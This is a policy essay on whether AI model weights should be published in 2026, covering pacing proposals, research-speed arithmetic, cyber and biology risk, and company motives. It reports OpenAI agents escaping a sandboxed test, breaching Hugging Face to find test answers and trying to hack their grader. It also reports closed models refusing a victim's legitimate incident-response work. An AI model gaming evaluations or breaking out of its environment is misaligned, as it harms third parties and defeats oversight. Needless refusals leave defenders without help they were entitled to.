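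Amodei's other reason for concern is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he thinks that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

Amodei thought slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He compares using them for that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

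In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Such limits are hard to define because companies have used AI for years on mundane jobs, such as writing code that filters training data. Amodei proposes a waiting period in a passage that *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

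Amodei presents this as a limit on what developers do with their own models, but it seems to imply a limit on publishing weights too. A company can keep its own researchers away from a model for 90 days, and on a closed service it can at least watch for customers who use the model to build competitors. It can do neither once it has published the weights. A waiting period that covered open models would have to delay publication for at least as long as it delayed research. A model could therefore have to wait even if it had passed all the cyber, biological and alignment tests that Amodei called for in July.

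### Zuckerberg's case against concentration

People who worry most about who controls AI draw a third conclusion. If a company can use its lead in AI to extend that lead, it might end up with far more capable AI than everyone else, and wide access looks like the remedy.

Mark Zuckerberg argued for wide access twice in the summer of 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July that the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. He asked whether a few institutions would restrict it or it would empower everyone.

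In his essay of 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg named control by a single entity as the biggest risk from AI (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). He called it "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe (Griffin and Wagner, *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*). He wants to deliver superintelligence to everyone because he expects people and institutions with competing interests to "naturally check and balance each other".

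Zuckerberg called open models a "positive and important force" for empowering people and for preventing a centralisation that he thinks could harm both safety and the economy, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. No other head of these companies has linked open weights to the balance of power as explicitly. But press accounts quote him on superintelligence and centralisation, not on AI that builds AI. It is again an inference that a widening lead creates a need for open weights, though he would probably accept it.

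As Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer noted at the time, Zuckerberg's argument has a gap. He worries that somebody else might monopolise powerful AI but says much less about the possibility that nobody can control it. Checks and balances work between people who want different things and can be held to account, but they may not help much if many copies of a model misbehave in the same way. The timing was also awkward, since the August essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company, according to the headline of Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

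He does accept some limits. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them.

A company can give everybody access to a model through an app without releasing its weights. In the example, the leader's advantage more than doubled even with a good open model available. To stop its lead from growing, the leader would have to publish models as good as those its own researchers use. Meta does not do this, since it keeps Wonder closed.

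Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the dispute as one between theories of danger, in which Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei fears that powerful capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Altman falls in between. He supports investment in open AI, but has also talked with the White House about tools for slowing AI development, which he wants governments to control. The two fears can coexist, and self-improvement ought to strengthen both. In the example, a leader without an open rival could stop improving its models for 16 months before the follower caught up. Amodei could see that as time for safety work, while Zuckerberg would see it as time in which nobody could check the leader.

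### What if chips are the limit?

The example assumes that better AI makes research faster without restriction. But researchers also spend time waiting for experiments, and the number they can run depends on how many chips they have.

Favaro and Clark call this problem Amdahl's law, after a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the whole. Their staff's estimates and METR's fit this pattern. Suppose 12 months of research consists of 8 months of work that AI can speed up and 4 months that it can't. If AI makes the first part four times faster, the 8 months shrink to 2, and the whole takes 6 months. Progress is then only twice as fast, even though individual researchers are four times as productive.

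Suppose also that the other 4 months are all spent waiting for chips. If an open model shortens a follower's 8 months to 3.5, the follower finishes in 7.5 months instead of 12, which gives the 1.6 in the earlier example.

| | Work AI can speed up | Waiting for chips | Total | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months | 1 |
| Leader's model | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 |
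| Open model | 3.5 months | 4 months | 7.5 months | 1.6 |
| Open model, half as many chips | 3.5 months | 8 months | 11.5 months | 1.04 |

The total can't fall below 4 months however good the leader's model becomes, so research can't go faster than three times the normal speed. As both companies approach that limit, the difference between their models matters less. If the leader's next model makes the first part 20 times faster and the next open model makes it 8 times faster, the two companies will do research at about 2.7 and 2.4 times the normal speed.

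On these assumptions, restricting chips holds a follower back far more than withholding weights does. Even with the open model, a follower with half as many chips works barely faster than normal, and after a year the lead is 15.5 months, almost as large as with equal chips and no open model. Amodei put chips first in July for other reasons, but that order makes even more sense if AI research is about to speed up. Favaro and Clark expect that under full self-improvement, the pace would depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to use it.

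The main weakness in the calculation is that AI may be able to make each experiment use less computing, which could shorten the 4 months of waiting. Anthropic's code-speeding test roughly measures this ability, although the company warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real gain in training speed. Some of the delay is also unrelated to chips. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code.

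AI researchers can be inexpensive to run. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could reach. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which a university could afford. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so a follower with a good open model and few chips might produce plenty of ideas but be unable to test them at that scale.

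### Models that nobody outside can use

There is stronger evidence for the second step, that the leader benefits first. When Anthropic asked its staff in March how much Mythos Preview helped them, most outsiders could not use the model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter techtrenches.dev, cites a post in which Amodei said the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He meant a market lead. The delay cost Anthropic sales, but its researchers had the model the whole time.

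Similarly, Axios reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra led to advances on ten major open problems in mathematics while the model was still unreleased.

Measurements of the capability gap between closed and open models start when a closed model goes on sale, so they leave out the months when its developer used it internally. Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, and an equally good open model appears three months after the sale. The company's researchers will have used their model for seven months before anyone else can download a comparable one.

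This is a problem for a proposal that reverses the usual argument by using open weights to slow the frontier down. On the day Amodei's first pacing essay came out, Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, urged him to call for a law requiring open weights for any model that a company offers to the public. Gold, a software engineer, thinks this would slow the frontier, presumably because companies would earn much less from each new model. He prefers it to the rules Amodei wants because he expects the leading companies to help write any complicated regulation and end up protected by it, while a simple duty to publish would be harder for them to shape in their favour.

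But Gold would exempt internal and research models. A company that believed AI could improve AI could stop selling new models and keep its best one for its own researchers, who would go on working at double speed. It would need another source of money for chips, which might stop a company like Anthropic that depends on selling its models, but would be much less of an obstacle for Google or Meta, which have advertising revenue. Gold's law might therefore slow the industry as a whole and still leave fewer people with access to the strongest AI.

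### Speeding up less careful developers

An open model that can help with AI research would speed up the work of anyone who downloads it, including people who work on safety. But a developer who skips safety work could put all of the gain into capabilities.

Favaro and Clark have a related worry. They think a slowdown would probably be good if it worked, but could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". They don't apply this to open weights, but it applies fairly easily. In the example, an open model cuts how long a leader could stop and still stay ahead from 16 months to 5.5. If Amodei is right that safety work needs another year or two, the open model removes most of the time in which a careful leader could do that work alone.

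This gives a cautious leader a good reason to want fewer strong open models. The public has less reason to accept the argument, because it assumes that the leader is the careful one and would use its lead to slow down. If the leader kept going at full speed, the 16 months it gained would benefit the company without improving safety.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial"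 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Work on alignment, security and safety can start immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

Outsiders have no good way to check either measure. According to techtrenches.dev, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides what counts as safety work and when its security is good enough. The newsletter adds that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in the prospectus for its share offering, as "more than a month". It still argues that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

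The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated what the measures would achieve. Lifland, writing for the group, gives results for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to automated AI research; about 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
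| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for all frontier companies | About 2 months to automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to automated white-collar work |

Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. It is small because only the training run stops, while Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods and can use what they learn in the later run. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and interrupts the process by which one model helps build the next. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and Lifland stresses that all of these numbers are very uncertain. The group would prefer longer waits, along with caps on the computing power companies use for AI research.

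Open models limit how long such a wait can last before the leader loses its advantage. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day gap behind the best closed models held, a company that obeyed a 90-day wait would have about three days, plus any time between the end of training and the start of sales, to use its new model for research before developers everywhere could download one about as good. A law that bound only American companies would make them wait while Moonshot and anyone using its weights did not have to. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a sixth of the gap, which may be why the company felt able to adopt it alone.

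## Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more

A law that delayed the release of strong open models would make little sense if those models made people safer on balance. The signatories of the July letter, including Microsoft, think they do, because they expect open weights to help people build both safeguards and defences. Amodei, in his reply for Anthropic, doubted both claims and thought wide access might well help attackers more. The signatories never explicitly compare defenders with attackers, but their argument depends on that comparison, because better defences would not make people safer if attacks improved faster.

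A safeguard limits what a model will do for its user, while a defence protects a target, such as a hospital's computers, from an attacker who may be using any model. The signatories could therefore be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Inventing safeguards and enforcing them

Researchers who hold a model's weights can check whether a safety method works without asking the developer's permission. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, does some safety research of its own that needs weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

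This is compatible with Amodei's worry that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Suppose a university studies an open model and finds a better way to stop models from helping criminals. Companies with closed models could add the method to their services, and open developers could build it into their next release, but anyone who preferred the old open version could keep using it. Open weights may well make safeguards easier to invent, which is mostly what the signatories have in mind, but harder to enforce, which is mostly what concerns Amodei.

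The evidence on enforcement favours Amodei. GLM-5.2, the leading open model before Kimi K3, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, got more mixed results. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but it appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese models CAISI had tested.

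These results partly reflect what Chinese developers chose to do, since they could have trained their models to refuse more.

To test the claim about invention, two equally skilled groups could study the same model, one with its weights and the other only through an API, while a third party counts how many flaws each group finds and how many of its fixes work. To test enforcement, independent researchers would need to find out whether someone with a realistic budget can remove a safeguard from a published model. Some research on that question already exists, and it concerns what a model learns in the first place.

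### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that cannot rely on refusals can try to keep the model from acquiring the dangerous ability. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It found that cyber-related material had ended up in the model's training text and practice tasks, and removed it from both while keeping general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

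K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version without the removal scored 90.5%. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, but the model still succeeded at most of the test and did better than its predecessor. The scores don't measure how much of the lost ability somebody could restore with further training.

Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. An open developer can easily meet that standard while closed models are well ahead. A model that meets it could still give thousands of people an ability they could previously get only through a monitored service. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, because organisations can use them to inspect their own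 software, including old systems that get little attention. Curbing K3.1 Pro's hacking ability presumably made it somewhat worse at that too.

Amodei's reply points to a more elaborate method that researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic developed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) begins with the problem that the same knowledge can help people make vaccines or weapons. A developer could train one model with virology for trusted laboratories and another without it for everyone else, but each extra version would need its own expensive training run.

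Their method, GRAM, produces all the versions in one training run. The researchers add small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Much of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later switch off or delete. A model with four modules can supply 16 versions, one for each combination of modules left on or off.

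The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 matches the same model after 60% of its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, topics that GRAM kept scored 0.95 on average. One topic that it removed scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen stories on that topic. Scores for removed topics stay well above zero because any model that has learned English can predict much of an unfamiliar text.

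The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM did about as well as filtering out the data, both at keeping subjects and at removing them. It did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Removed subjects then scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which can't remove a virology paper that nobody has labelled. With GRAM, much of what the model learned from such papers seems to have ended up in the virology module. This could matter a lot in practice, because nobody can label trillions of words without mistakes.

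Removal also became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion, roughly 600 times as many as the largest model in the study, and Roland and colleagues have not checked whether the trend continues that far. They also don't know how the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, would affect the separation. They tested whether an adversary with a small budget could recover the removed knowledge, and they expect that a bigger effort would recover part of it, even from a model that never saw the data.

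Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete a model's dangerous modules before publishing its weights. A developer that wants only one public version can instead filter its data once and train as usual. GRAM saves money when the developer also wants a complete version for approved customers, so it fits a company like OpenAI or Anthropic better than one that publishes its best model.

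The method probably also suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model that knows little virology can still be useful to nearly everyone, but a good programmer has to be able to spot mistakes in code, some of which are security flaws. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap this much, and Moonshot's 81% is consistent with that warning.

### The breach of Hugging Face

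Both sides of this argument cite the same incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype in an isolated environment. It had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products to measure the most they could do. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. It found no sign that they had any aim beyond passing.

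Hugging Face detected the intrusion, partly with AI, before it knew who was responsible, and then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried commercial closed models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which had to include real attack material. Fortune (2026) reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it had to leave the company.

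This story appeals to supporters of open weights because closed models carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help the victim, and an open model helped instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

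Amodei cites the breach as a warning about what capable, misaligned agents might soon do. It also supports his doubts about open weights, though less directly. OpenAI's models carried out the breach with their usual safeguards reduced or switched off, and anyone can run an open model in roughly that condition. OpenAI could shut down its prototype afterwards and restrict access to it, which nobody could have done with a model whose weights were already published.

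The incident shows that safety filters can lock out a legitimate investigator when help is urgently needed, and that a defender can get valuable help from an open model months behind the frontier. We can infer very little from it about the general balance between attackers and defenders, because no criminal was involved and the attacking models weren't open. We also can't infer from one successful defence how many attacks the same open model has made possible elsewhere.

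Vetted access may be another way to avoid the lockout. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models. That helps a well-known AI company, but a small hospital is unlikely to have enrolled before an attack. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need one. This is sensible advice, but it depends on someone continuing to publish such models.

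### How much warning defenders get

Closed-model developers' customers, including many defenders, can use the strongest closed models before open models catch up. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards.

AISI used two kinds of test to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it was nearly seven months behind, though AISI considers this result weaker evidence because the test used fewer networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

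| Estimate | Open models tested | Gap in cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's figure is higher, but the two organisations use different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

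*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had become good enough to make the dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos pointless. Tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest this was slightly premature. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and it got further on average than GLM-5.2, which had reached only step 11. An attacker who can make ten attempts may care more about the best result than the average.

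Price matters for the same reason. At list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it on about 70 networks for the price of one Opus run. Cheap models help defenders too, though a defender usually has only its own network to check.

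Closed models have improved a lot since then. In results AISI published in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one of them will be able to do the same by about the middle of 2027. The network had no active defenders, and a British official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The same official thinks many real companies' networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

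### Software can be fixed, but often isn't

The signatories' case is strongest for software. Once someone fixes a flaw, the fix costs almost nothing to copy and can protect every user. Defenders can also examine their own code before an attacker sees it. The pilot of a British government project, for example, used frontier AI to check government code and found hundreds of possible weaknesses, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

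In a larger example from the autumn, AI helped researchers discover two critical flaws in a programming language that runs 70% of the world's websites. Governments and companies rushed out updates, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. This is how the signatories would like flaws to be found and fixed, although the article does not specify whether the AI was open or closed.

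So far, attackers seem to have benefited from the open models themselves sooner than defenders have. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities they typically lacked.

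This is the best real-world evidence for Amodei's view, but it has a major gap. The NCSC doesn't separate the use of open models from the use of illegal resellers, which sell access to companies' closed, hosted models. Without open models, some of these attackers would presumably have bought stolen access instead. They would have paid more and risked having the developer cut them off.

Security professionals wrote the hacking software to test their clients' systems, and criminals then adopted it, which complicates the argument for both sides. Something similar could happen with any model that is good at finding security flaws, whoever its developer meant it for.

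The NCSC expects AI to eventually become the best defence against such attacks, but says defensive programmes will take time to mature, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. In the meantime, it recommends basic precautions, such as taking unnecessary services off the internet and replacing default passwords. An organisation that neglects these precautions is unlikely to be using a powerful model to audit its code, so wide access helps its attackers more than it helps the organisation.

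Delays in installing fixes are another problem. Suppose users install a fix 10 days after it becomes public, and attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw. Users who update are safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, those same users are vulnerable for 9 days, even if AI also helped someone write the fix in an hour.

Epoch AI found that this is already a practical concern. In October it reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before they reached users. Firefox can update millions of computers quickly, but a factory running 20-year-old equipment may have no fix to install. The British official who commented on AISI's December results wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours. If they could, the signatories' claim about defence would be much more plausible.

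### Biology

Amodei used a virus as his example of attackers outpacing defenders because defenders have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and AI can shorten only some of those steps.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Four to seven months is a short but useful warning for a software company. Developing a defence against a new virus can take years, so even a stable gap would offer little protection there. The gap was also measured only for cyber ability, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. However, SaferAI's tests suggest that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well.

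There is less evidence about attackers in biology than in software. Good answers to biology questions don't prove that a model could guide an unskilled person through real laboratory work, where materials, equipment and practical experience may matter more than information. Open models could also help defenders, such as a university in a poor country working on a vaccine or early detection of outbreaks. But these defenses would need to be ready before an attack to make much difference, because a vaccine that arrives two years later can't help the people who fell ill first.

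The pre-release testing that Amodei wants could answer some of these questions. Researchers could have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model, and measure how much the model helps. Amodei's example would be much weaker if a strong model made no difference to beginners. If it made a large difference, the signatories would need a better answer than broad defensive access.

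Testing a model before release can't show how quickly the rest of the world will adapt to it. To measure this for software, researchers would have to compare how many attacks succeeded, and how long organisations took to fix flaws, before and after a capable open model came out. They would also have to know which model each attacker used. When Hugging Face was attacked, it could not tell at first whether the attacker was running an open or a closed model.

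Governments and developers could partly avoid this problem by watching what attackers and defenders do with a new ability during the months when only closed models have it and the developer can still cut off access. They could then decide whether anyone should publish the weights of a similarly capable model. A few months might be enough to judge the danger to software. In biology, a few months without an attack would prove very little, because the event Amodei fears would be rare and a single case could be catastrophic.

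## Telling a safety belief from a commercial interest

The evidence on whether open weights help attackers more than defenders is thin enough that an honest person could take either side. Most AI companies have taken the side that suits their business, so each camp suspects the other of presenting a commercial interest as a principle.

### The charge against closed-model companies

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they regulate, often by keeping competitors out. It doesn't require bribery or even a bad rule. Suppose a safety test costs every developer $20 million a year. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in August. The test would cost a company that size 0.03% of its revenue, but it would cost a startup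 with $50 million in revenue 40%. The large company might welcome the test even if the test never caught a dangerous model.

For more than a year, David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises the White House, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2025 he said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The day after Kimi K3 came out, Sacks told Axios that the danger to America was "bureaucratic controls" promoted by "companies seeking regulatory capture".

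Critics make the same charge against OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, they fear that rules written in the name of safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. The investor Bill Gurley said more bluntly that one faction wants "OpenAI and Anthropic to own everything".

Sacks has at other times insisted that the motive is money, but on a podcast in March 2026 he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks may also have interests of his own. Gizmodo notes that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold much of their AI holdings, but that questions about his position remained.

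Amodei conceded part of the charge in July. He wrote that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Nobody outside the company can check this denial. In August he gave a more useful answer on X, which Kahn describes. He said Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and he pointed to exemptions for developers with low revenue or small training budgets.

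In the example, an exemption would save the startup the whole $20 million. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks this is the right structure, but says in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

### The charge against Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta

Forlini argued in July that everybody speaking against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia and Microsoft gain when free models increase demand for chips and cloud computing, and Meta expects open releases to win it market share.

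Palantir, which signed the letter at launch, had a similar interest. According to AI Central, its chief executive, Alex Karp, complained on television on 1 July that charging businesses by the token had "gone completely wrong". The company also announced that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies.

These companies are accused of playing down a danger because the harm would not fall on them. If somebody uses a published model to attack a hospital, the companies that sold the chips and rented out the servers have already received their money. A company can also benefit from blocking a rule, just as it can from writing one. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and later took back $25 million, according to the reporter Teddy Schleifer, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and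 Troubling*. Mowshowitz describes this as money spent to oppose regulation.

AI Central makes the same point about Anthropic's July proposals, since limits on chips and distillation protect a company's investment in training a frontier model. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls the discussion "extremely opportunistic" and suspects that everyone involved keeps it shallow on purpose.

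### Why a convenient opinion proves little

Suppose you think a company is equally likely to believe that open weights are dangerous or to care only about sales, which a warning would help. If it would warn about open weights 90% of the time in either case, hearing the warning should leave your estimate that the company believes it at 50%.

Now suppose the company says something that would cost it sales, which a purely self-interested company would say only 10% of the time. The probability that it means what it says rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. So we learn most from statements and actions that are much more likely under one motive than the other.

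A safety belief and a commercial interest can also cause each other. People who think it reckless to publish powerful models will tend to found a company that sells access instead, and then they earn money from their belief. People who start with the business may come to believe whatever justifies it. A self-interested claim can still be true. Amodei could be right that a capable model could help someone build a biological weapon, however much Anthropic earns from saying so.

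Motives matter mainly when we have to take a company's word for something, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is or where a threshold should go. Four questions can help distinguish a safety belief from a commercial interest: whether the company held the view before the view was profitable, whether the view hurts its business now, whether it says the same in private as in public, and whether the rule it proposes would bind its own products.

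### Views held before they paid

OpenAI has the best-documented history, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against it made many private messages public. TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that in one of the older exchanges Musk, a co-founder, answered "yup" to a comment that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. OpenAI had no model to sell then, so this is fair evidence that some of its caution came before its revenue.

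The later messages discuss weakening competitors. On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do this before Stability AI, then known for its open models, released a similar model. In texts quoted by TechYes, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company wasn't going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wrote of "maintaining lead, reducing competition".

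OpenAI's case is almost the reverse of the usual capture story, because a closed-model company planned to use an open model against its competitors. OpenAI again became interested in open weights in February 2025, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1. Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", though not everyone there agreed (Willison, 2025). When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, it told reporters it was giving users what they wanted, while Fortune (2025) described the release as a strategic response to rivals. OpenAI has tended to show interest in publishing weights when another developer's open model was doing well.

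Amodei says he has held his views for many years, but the essay he cites, *The Adolescence of Technology*, dates from January 2026. Kahn's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was already running at up to $9 billion a year by then, so the essay doesn't show that his views came before the commercial interest. Anthropic also kept its weights private in its early years, when it had few customers, but a company that merely planned to sell access would have done the same.

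Meta opened and closed its models as its competitive position changed. Someone who wants open models as a check on concentrated power should want them however well Meta's own models score on benchmarks. Checking whether a company's position changes with its commercial interest doesn't work for Nvidia, because its interest has stayed the same. It sold chips before anyone published a large language model, and wider use of AI would never have hurt its business.

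### What the views cost now

Amodei's opposition to a ban is modest evidence that his safety concerns are sincere. Anthropic would have gained from a ban, but the White House was already denying that it planned a blanket one. Anthropic and Nvidia agreed on that one question, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) noted.

Anthropic has also spent heavily to promote its views. In February it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But a company trying to capture its regulator would spend money in the same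 way. The six-week delay to its next training run is better evidence of a safety belief, because it gives rivals time without giving Anthropic any influence over the rules.

OpenAI gave up very little by signing the July letter. Meta gave up more by publishing Muse Spark Open, although strong free rivals had already reduced what it could earn from a closed version. Nvidia gives up almost nothing by supporting open weights, unless doing so annoys OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers.

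### Public statements and private lobbying

During the week of the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic were also talking to officials. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express cites five unnamed people close to the discussions who said both companies had lobbied regulators with concerns about Chinese open-weight models. Three unnamed people said executives and investors had used arguments about the global economy, AI safety and national security to try to persuade regulators to tighten restrictions on these models.

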